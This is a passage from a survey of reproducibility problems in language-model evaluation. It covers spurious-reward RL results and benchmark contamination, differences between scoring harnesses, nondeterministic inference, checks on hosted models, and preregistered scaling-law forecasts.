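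A higher starting score for the untrained model weakens the headline result. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH500, about 15 points higher than Shao and colleagues did. Against that baseline, the random-reward model's 70.8% would be a gain of 6.5 points, though the two figures come from different test setups. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards*, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported starting scores well below the official or standardized ones. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly measured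 untrained one. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore come from models learning to handle the test's prompt and answer format.

### Memorized test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models completed it word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
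|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, it scored 2%. A model is unlikely to complete half of a benchmark's questions verbatim without having trained on them, so this is strong evidence of contamination.

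To test whether contamination explains the effect of random rewards, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems no model could have seen. It builds random expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps, or 700 with ten, and tested it on 300 others. The answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit, with less for larger errors.

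Correct rewards raised the score steadily, past the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most a small gain on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. Performance collapsed when the reward was reversed so that better answers earned less.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorized answers, and that the experiment rules out mathematical ability as the cause. The second conclusion is too strong because the experiment changed several things at once. The new problems were unseen and were arithmetic instead of word problems, and training used fewer questions and a different kind of reward. A problem-solving habit that helps on MATH500 might not help with a ten-step decimal calculation. A better test would change only whether the model had seen the questions.

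### Method or memory

The two teams agree that models learn no mathematics from random rewards, and that these rewards, through clipping, bring out something Qwen acquired in pretraining. Wu and colleagues even use the same clipping formula. They argue that clipping favors memorized answers because their tokens have very high probabilities, while tokens in the ten-step arithmetic problems have probabilities nearer 0.5. The teams disagree about what Qwen acquired. A higher score reflects a real ability if Qwen acquired a useful method, but if it acquired the answers, the score is no evidence of how it will do on new problems.

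Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when researchers change the numbers in familiar benchmark questions. Verbatim recall can't explain this, which is some evidence that the model uses a method. However, Shao and colleagues also found that the model stopped writing code when they told the same problem as a different story, so the method seems tied to familiar wording.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability, during training on wrong labels. On MATH500, Qwen's perplexity fell on the answers but rose on the full text. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They then copied internal signals from a checkpoint trained by Shao and colleagues into the original Qwen model, layer by layer, and traced the recovered answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or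 weakening particular neurons in those layers, they could raise or lower scores on the benchmarks they considered contaminated.

These interventions are good evidence that the layers matter. But Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also happen if the model had switched to a better method. They also chose MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because its scores changed so much, although Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in the partial-question test. A large gain there is hard to explain by memorized text alone. On LiveMathBench, where gains were small, the same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards, which Yan and colleagues attributed to better formatting.

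*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account and notes that its own training datasets aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That doesn't settle whether the model had seen the test questions. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), adds a third explanation, the strength of the starting model. Supporters of this explanation argue that the clipping bias is too small to matter and report gains outside the Qwen family. The review calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Memorization almost certainly contributes on MATH500, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. A study that varied one of these factors at a time could show how much each contributes.

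### Which gains survive a common test

Many papers had reported gains from reinforcement learning on Qwen models and their descendants, but each paper used its own test software, settings and number of repeats. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the released models on one kind of rented machine with one software package. They tuned the sampling settings for each model, then averaged results over ten seeds on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones.

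Ten of the models were made by applying reinforcement learning to two distilled models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math. Only one of the ten, DeepScaleR, improved significantly across benchmarks. Two more, II-Thought and FastCuRL, had modest gains that didn't clearly carry over to AIME 2025. The other seven showed no meaningful improvement, though two of them were trained to give shorter answers rather than better ones. None of the three versions of Open-RS was significantly better than the model it started from, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks.

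Noise can produce such gains. The smaller distilled model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. If a researcher tests two equally good models once each and both vary this much, the second will beat the first by at least 10 points about 7% of the time.

Models trained directly from Qwen's base models held up better. The table has the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

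| Model | MATH500 | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 34.9 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 34.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Alibaba's own instruct version | 82.9 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this as overfitting. The difference also fits the partial-question test, in which Qwen could complete some questions from 2024 and none from 2025. But AIME 2025 is harder, so a modest improvement in skill might not show up there. The gains of 13 to 18 points on MinervaMath are more encouraging, because Qwen had hardly memorized that benchmark's questions. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models carried over to AIME 2025 more reliably than reinforcement learning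 did, but those solutions gave the models much more information than a reward of 0 or 1.

The seeds in this study control only how a finished model samples its answers, so the error bars leave out variation between repeated reinforcement learning runs. A common test can show that a gain is real for one checkpoint, but not that the method would produce it again.

### A base model with searchable data

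Outside researchers can search the training text of a fully open model, but they can only infer Qwen's training data from its behavior. For this reason, the Allen Institute included a setting called RL-Zero in *Olmo 3*, where reinforcement learning starts directly from the 7-billion-parameter base model, with public data and code.

The institute collected mathematics problems from four public datasets, then removed duplicates, text in other languages and all but one question from each cluster of similar ones. It also removed any problem that overlapped with the pretraining, mid-training or test data. Finally, it dropped problems that the base model solved in eight out of eight attempts, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. About 13,300 problems remained.

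With correct rewards, scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. The institute then ran the spurious-reward check, using the same problems with random rewards, and scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark. This comparison is cleaner than any available for Qwen because both arms used the same starting weights and problems, and the institute had already searched for leaked questions.

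The institute takes the flat result as evidence that it had kept the test questions out of the training data, but the search is better evidence. OLMo 2 hadn't gained from random rewards either, so perhaps Olmo models don't respond to them even when contamination is present. The institute could test this by adding test questions to an Olmo model's training data and repeating the check. The response can also depend on the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction came before the tokens. Whether a model gains from random rewards doesn't settle whether its training data was contaminated. Random rewards are still a useful placebo, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends them for that purpose, along with tests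 on several model families.

### What a known history leaves uncontrolled

Experiments that start from a released base model don't vary its training data, even when researchers can search that data. The Olmo 3 mid-training mix includes instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Reinforcement learning from the base model therefore starts with a model that has already been trained on something close to the task. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Olmo 3, compared two early versions of the base model with different mid-training. In the version with too little reasoning data, answers stayed short during reinforcement learning, and the model didn't learn to check its work or go back and correct mistakes. A researcher who had tested a new algorithm only on that version might have wrongly attributed these failures to the algorithm.

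The starting point and baseline can also change between releases. In December 2025 the institute published Olmo 3.1 versions of the mathematics and code models after longer, more stable training, so a new method may show a larger gain over the November baseline than over the December one. Undisclosed data can also influence a model through text that other models wrote. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained partly on preferred answers written by Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, whose training data is undisclosed. RL-Zero, a separate branch of the family, skips this preference-training stage.

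All of these RL-Zero results also come from one family, although other families, including Apertus and Marin, have public training data. In October 2026 the Marin project released Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that everything needed to reproduce Snowball is public, and that the project keeps the data, code and design decisions for more than 100 post-trained versions, some of which had reinforcement learning with checked answers. Researchers could test a method on both Olmo 3 and Snowball. If it worked on only one, the cause would be as unclear as it was with Qwen and Llama, but researchers could search both models' training data for it.

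## Scoring a finished model, locally and through a provider

Two teams tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and got scores 15 points apart. They used the same weights and problems, so the gap came from how they ran the test. Researchers can control every part of the test if they download the model, but only some of it if they pay a provider to run the model. The provider may change the rest without telling them.

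### One benchmark scored three ways

In 2023, Hugging Face's public leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower MMLU scores than Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the scores came from different test software. Hugging Face then ran the same models through three programs: the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness (lm-eval).

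All three programs showed the model five solved examples before each question. Their prompts differed slightly. For instance, lm-eval left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. They also had different rules for deciding which answer the model had chosen:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
- HELM had the model write its answer, so a model that wrote anything other than the correct letter got no credit.
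- lm-eval, in the version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

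On MMLU, LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B by 8 points under the original code and loses to it by 4 under lm-eval. Adding a constant would not convert one set of scores into the other, because lm-eval lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points and raised Falcon 7B's by 10. Hugging Face points out that someone who retrained LLaMA 65B perfectly and scored it with lm-eval would think the training had failed. Contributors later changed lm-eval to match the original code, so "MMLU, scored with lm-eval" is ambiguous without a version number.

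### Answer format and answer length

Two scores for the same model can also differ when the benchmark and the number of examples match. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC Challenge. Hugging Face's leaderboard gave Llama 2 13B 59.4% and Llama 3 8B 60.2%, which makes them look about equal. Meta's own figures were 67.6% and 78.6%. Both used 25 examples, but the leaderboard didn't show the model the answer options (the cloze format), while Meta showed them with letters.

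The better format depends on the model. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested several models on ARC Challenge without examples. Switching from cloze to lettered options raised Mixtral 8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to chance. EleutherAI had trained GPT-NeoX on its own corpus, the Pile. Biderman and colleagues, who develop lm-eval, say that if lettered options had been customary at the time, they might have concluded that the Pile was worthless.

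The format matters most in short pretraining experiments. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model throughout its training. On MMLU with lettered options, it stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores already showed that it was learning. Most of the data and architecture experiments described earlier used fewer tokens than that. With lettered options alone, researchers might have seen no difference between two corpora, even if models had learned much more from one than from the other.

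Cloze scoring needs a rule for answer length because every additional token lowers an answer's total probability. For example, a model might assign a log probability of −6 to a wrong answer of 6 characters and −12 to a right answer of 24 characters. The wrong answer scores higher on total probability, but the right answer scores higher per character (−0.5 versus −1.0). Another rule compares each answer's probability with and without the question, which helps when answers contain unusual words. Gu and colleagues found that the best rule varied by benchmark. Using one fixed rule for each benchmark lowered scores by about a point at most, on average, compared with choosing the best rule for every model.

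### Standards for running a test

OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues proposed, fixes these choices in advance for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It specifies the exact prompt, five hand-picked examples and a rule for answer length. The researcher runs each benchmark in both the lettered and cloze formats and reports the better score, so weak and strong models can appear in the same table. Llama 3 70B, for example, scores 93.7% on ARC Challenge in the lettered format and only 69.0% in cloze. However, OLMES doesn't correct for training on the test task, so a model trained on lettered questions keeps that advantage.

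Biderman and colleagues leave more choices to the researcher. Each benchmark in lm-eval has default settings, which users can change in a configuration file. Where common practices conflict, the defaults usually follow those of the companies that train large models, partly because outsiders often can't rerun those models and have to copy the companies' setup to make comparisons. They ask researchers to publish their code, prompts, generation settings and rules for extracting answers, along with a measure of uncertainty. The default error bars in lm-eval cover only variation from the choice of questions, so researchers have to measure variation between repeated runs themselves.

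The two sets of recommendations differ on how to average MMLU scores. OLMES weights the 57 subjects equally and reports that the choice makes little difference, while Biderman and colleagues weight every question equally and say the choice can move a score by several points. Even a project built around uniform prompts may need exceptions. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used the same prompts for every model except Claude.

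In 2026, researchers still have no single standard. The closest is naming the lm-eval task and version, which Biderman and colleagues call the de facto way to report a score. Newer projects try to standardize the records instead of the tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a shared format for results and their settings, because different programs give different scores for what is supposedly the same evaluation. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, contributors can have a score displayed on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. Readers can use these records to find out why two scores may not be comparable.

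### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Even at zero, where the model always takes the most probable token (a method called greedy decoding), the same prompt often gives different text from one run to the next.

In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

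The cause is the number of requests the server handles at once. A server groups requests into a batch and runs them through the model together. If the batch is large, each processor can calculate a whole sum for one request. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some processors idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces and combines the results. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

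According to He, the results of generating text don't normally depend on the order in which processors finish, though many people had blamed that order for differing outputs. It does affect the backward pass of training. He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same numbers every time. A server that receives an identical batch will also give identical answers, but users don't control the batch.

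The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Standard attention software, for instance, might divide 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 one time and into a different number of pieces the next. He fixed the size of the pieces, so that 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The main drawback is slower generation. Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first fixed-order version. Improving the attention code reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard software, although Thinking Machines had put little work into making the fixed-order version fast. The answers are also identical only when generated on the same kind of chip with the same software version.

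Reinforcement learning has a related problem because developers often generate answers with one program and update the weights with another. In one of He's experiments, the two programs rounded differently and the reward collapsed partway through training. Training remained stable when he made their arithmetic identical or applied a standard correction for the mismatch.

### How much rounding changes a score

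A different step in a long solution might change a benchmark score, though a different phrase for a birthplace wouldn't on most benchmarks. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, for 12 setups in all. They kept the weights, questions and prompts the same. They compared BF16, a common format that stores numbers with two or three significant digits, with FP32, which keeps about seven.

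The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, which give rounding errors more chances to change the output. Two tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny rounding error can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterward may change too. In BF16, over 90% of the first DeepSeek model's answers on MATH500 differed somewhere between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Accuracy varied by only about a percentage point, so most of the changed answers must still have reached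 the same result.

A standard deviation of 9.2 points is fewer than three answers on AIME's 30 questions, but it makes a single greedy run nearly useless for comparing models, since the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as consistent. FP32 makes runs on different setups agree almost every time, whereas He's fixed-order software makes repeated runs on one setup exactly the same.

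Even a greedy score that repeats exactly comes from only one answer to each problem. If small rounding changes could have produced anything from 40% to 58%, higher precision makes one of those scores repeatable but doesn't show whether it is typical. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers with enough compute sample several answers at a nonzero temperature and report the average with error bars.

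They say that precision affects these averages too, but their evidence for this is weaker. With 16 attempts per AIME question, the DeepSeek-Qwen model's average had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Ordinary sampling could explain most of this variation. The 4.8-point standard deviation that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for a smaller DeepSeek model would fall to 1.2 points after averaging 16 runs. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation across setups was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Averaging many attempts therefore seems to remove most of the variation between setups, at least for models of this size.

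### What a provider controls

With a hosted model, the provider chooses the chip, precision and batch size, and also controls much of what happens between the prompt and the answer:

| Variable | What a user can usually do | What the user can't see or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Version | request a dated version, if the provider offers one | whether the same weights stay behind the name |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | write one | any instructions the provider adds |
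| Routing | choose a provider | which machine or variant of the model handles a request |
| Quantization (storing weights at lower precision) | look for a disclosure | whether and how the provider does it |
| Safety filters | record refusals | whether the model or a separate filter refused |
| Retirement | look up the date | how long the model stays available |

Many providers also hide the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. Biderman and colleagues note that this rules out many standard tests, including cloze scoring. Researchers instead have to let the model write an answer and extract it from the text, which adds another source of variation. To compare a hosted model with a downloaded one, they need to score both from written answers, even though the downloaded model would allow other methods.

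### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Updates can change a hosted model's answers without changing its common name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using the same prompts, a temperature of 0.1 and the default system prompt. On a task that asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version no longer worked step by step when asked to.

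In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the conclusion many readers drew from this, that GPT-4 had gotten worse. They distinguish a model's capability, which comes mostly from pretraining, from its behavior in response to a particular prompt, which fine-tuning can easily change. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that all four snapshots were mostly guessing. The March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so accuracy on a test made up entirely of primes collapsed when the model's usual guess changed.

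Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and composites, so always guessing "prime" would score only 50%. The March model's 84.0% comes from this version. But the result doesn't refute the objection, because the composites were a random sample and most of them were easy. A rule that calls a number composite only if it ends in an even digit or 5 would also score about 84%, so the result doesn't show that the March model did more than look at the last digit, though it may have. Narayanan and Kapoor had used harder composites, with no factor below 30.

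The scoring rules also contributed to the changes. In March, GPT-3.5 often answered "No" first and then reasoned its way to the correct "Yes", which counted as wrong. On a programming task, the June GPT-4 added text around its code, so its output no longer ran as submitted. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Chen and colleagues hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

A published score measures behavior under one prompt, so a change in behavior is enough to stop anyone from reproducing the score. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point, while rightly noting that none of this demonstrates a loss of capability. They add that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months at the time.

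### Checking which model a provider runs

Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and some alter it to save money. Even an unaltered model can give varying answers to the same prompt, so a user can't detect the change by comparing single answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares collections of answers instead.

They draw samples from the original weights and from the provider, using the same prompts and settings. For any two answers to the same prompt, the similarity k is based on how many positions contain the same character. If y and y′ are answers from the original weights, and z and z′ are answers from the provider, the distance between the two sources is

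E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Suppose two answers from the original model match in 30 positions on average, two from the provider match in 40, and one from each match in 28. The distance is 30 + 40 − 2 × 28 = 14. If both sources had the same distribution of answers, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero. To judge whether 14 could be due to chance, the researcher can pool the answers, split them randomly into two groups many times, and count how often the distance is at least 14.

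In simulations with about 10 answers for each of 25 prompts, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%. The alterations included watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-written) and lower precision.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine providers. Eleven differed from Meta's weights: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider learned of the results before publication.

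A provider can fail the test because of a watermark, lower precision or a mistake in the sampling settings, so a failure doesn't mean that it has swapped the model or made it worse. On a programming benchmark, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between versions. An altered model could also pass, because the test of real providers used a stricter threshold than the simulations and compared characters instead of tokens, both of which make alterations harder to detect.

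The test needs a trusted sample to compare against, and outsiders can't generate one from the original weights of closed models such as GPT-5 because they don't have them. But they can compare a reseller's answers with those from the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three unofficial resellers. One sold answers as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 that differed significantly from OpenAI's own on a mathematics test and a science test. Researchers can also save answers from an official service and test later ones against them, which would reveal a change over time but not its cause.

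### Snapshots, retirement and preserved weights

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer dated model versions and publish their retirement dates. A dated name helps a second team request the same version while it's available, but the provider can still change the filters, hardware or batch size. Once the version is retired, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise protects models that published research depends on from being permanently lost, but it doesn't guarantee outside access. Researchers repeating an old result would still need the company to run the model for them. Researchers who download a model, such as Kimi K3, can keep their own copy.

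### What to record when using a hosted model

A paper can't list settings that the provider hides, but it can preserve a good deal:

- the provider, the exact model name, the dates of the requests and any version information that came back with the answers;
- the full prompts, including the system prompt, and every sampling setting, with a note of those left at their defaults;
- every raw answer, including refusals and errors;
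- the code and version number of the test software, including the rule for extracting answers;
- the number of repeats and how much the scores varied between them;
- several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, so that others can test later whether the model has changed.

Running an open-weight model through the same test and publishing its answers also helps, because other researchers can rerun that model after the hosted one has disappeared. If they get the same score, their copy of the test probably works, and a different result on a newer hosted version is more likely to come from the model or its provider.

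Saved answers remain useful even if nobody can run the model again. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and responses, and Narayanan and Kapoor used the data to show that the March GPT-4 had listed possible factors without checking them. Anyone can score those answers with a different rule, but trying a new prompt would require the model.

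## Small runs, forecasts and several experiments in one run

Hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model twice to measure the effect of one change. Researchers use cheaper designs instead, and each relies on an assumption that the full experiment wouldn't need.

### What each design puts at risk

König and colleagues describe three approaches. In the proxy approach, researchers run a controlled experiment but replace the model, the treatment or the outcome with a substitute that needs fewer resources. In the observational approach, they compare models that other people trained. In the single-run approach, they make several comparisons within one training run, either by comparing parts of the data or by calculating what would have happened without the treatment. The table shows how each design affects the four kinds of validity.

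| Design | Statistical | Internal | External | Construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy models | good with enough runs | good | main risk | usually unaffected |
| Proxy treatments and outcomes | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected | main risk |
| Released models | at risk in small samples | main risk, from confounding | at risk if effects differ between families | unaffected unless combined with a proxy |
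| One run, parts compared with each other | good with many parts | main risk, from interference | an average may not fit any one part | usually unaffected |
| One run, calculated comparison | depends on the method | main risk, from interference | depends on the method | depends on the method |

"Unaffected" only means that the design adds no new problem. A benchmark that measures reasoning badly is just as bad in a full-scale experiment.

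Proxy models have a good record for predicting loss. DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But its scaling law changed with the composition of the pretraining data, so a law fitted to one corpus can make wrong predictions for another. Researchers also can't use small models to measure how a treatment affects a skill that only larger models have. König and colleagues point out that no number of small runs can prove that a result holds at a larger scale, so someone has to train a larger model to check.

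The best-known failure of a proxy treatment is using fine-tuning to measure how much private pretraining text a model reveals, which overstates the amount. A developer who trusts the inflated figure may accept a worse model in exchange for privacy protection it doesn't need. Proxy outcomes can also fail. Researchers sometimes reduce testing by estimating a benchmark score from a small sample of the questions, but these estimates have been unreliable for the best models.

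For released models, the clearest failure is a comparison on GSM8K, where newer models' 19-point lead nearly vanished once every model had the same practice. Influence functions, a single-run method, estimate how a model would change if its developer removed one training document. They approximate removal by calculating the effect of slightly reducing the document's weight, which requires no retraining. This works for simple models such as linear regression, but its assumptions fail for large neural networks.

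Researchers who combine designs take on the risks of each. For example, if they compare released models and fill in the missing data columns with estimates, the comparison may be confounded and the estimates may not measure the right thing.

### Fitting a curve and testing it

Researchers usually use proxy models to forecast a larger one. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, loss falls along a power law as model size, data and compute grow, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. The version below includes a floor E, as Chinchilla's formula does, so only the part of the loss above E follows the straight line:

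L(C) = E + kC^(−γ)

Suppose a team trains small models with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, trying several model sizes at each budget and keeping the one with the lowest loss. These losses are 3.50, 3.09 and 2.76. The team then fits the curve. With the floor E at 1.50, the losses exceed the floor by 2.00, 1.59 and 1.26, so each tenfold increase in compute leaves about 79% of the previous excess. Three more tenfold increases would leave 0.63, so the forecast for 10²³ FLOPs is 2.13. The team publishes this forecast with the recipe, then trains the large model and compares its loss with the forecast.

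Publishing the forecast before the large run finishes matters because several curves can fit the same small runs. With E at 1.00, a curve fits all three of these losses to within 0.01 but gives a forecast of 2.04. If the team waited until the large run had finished, it could choose whichever curve came closer to the result.

A small error in the forecast loss can also hide a large difference in efficiency. On the first curve, reaching a loss 1% below the forecast at 10²³ FLOPs would take about 40% more compute, and reaching a loss 0.2% below it would take about 7% more. These figures depend on the invented curve, but they show why a forecast must be very accurate to help judge modest improvements.

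### Marin's published forecasts

Marin, a project that trains models in public, has tested this method at larger scales. Its first test was Delphi, a suite of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, one recipe determines the model size and training settings for any compute budget, so the settings change with scale by a fixed rule. The largest run trained on about 250 times as many tokens as the reference run, and the rule for training length alone cut its learning rate to about a fifth.

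At each small budget, the team trained models of different sizes to find the best balance between parameters and data. One of them, described in Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, was trained on only about one token per parameter. Such an unbalanced run helps to show where the best size lies. The team then forecast the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters trained on about 600 billion tokens, using 300 times less compute than training that model took. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

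The next forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Percy Liang gives the forecast loss as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), and a summary published with the post reports that the run achieved a lower loss. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, puts the forecast error within 1%. Together, these reports imply a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

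| Model | Training compute, in FLOPs | Result against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | 10²³ | within 0.2% |
| Mixture of experts, 129 billion | about 10²³ | within 1% |
| Snowball, 67 billion | about 1.2 × 10²³ | within 1% |
| Marin 535B-A23B, 535 billion | about 2.7 × 10²⁴ | on track in early September 2026 |

For the 535-billion-parameter model, which has 23 billion active parameters, the team trained a ladder of four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. This took about 1% of the compute planned for the final run, according to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, describes the forecast in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) as a score on Paloma, a standard set of texts for measuring loss. The team based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller and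 posted it on GitHub. About two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the run was matching the predictions. Pretraining ended on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens.

This forecast is a weaker test of the scaling law than Delphi's. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model during training. According to Dial, the data mix then changed twice, and the training sequences grew from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. If the model did better than forecast, any of these changes could be the reason, so only a worse result would clearly count against the forecast.

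The small runs also exposed faults. Without a penalty on large output values, the loss diverged in long training runs, so the team kept the penalty. In another test, the team applied its optimizer's size constraint to the embedding layer of a small model, and training looked stable. But when the team raised that layer's learning rate by 20%, its largest gradient spike rose from about 6 times the median to about 60 times, and at 40% it reached about 700 times, so the team removed the constraint from that layer. A third fault appeared about once in 10,000 steps in one run out of ten, so a team that trained only a few short models could easily have missed it.

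### What a correct forecast leaves open

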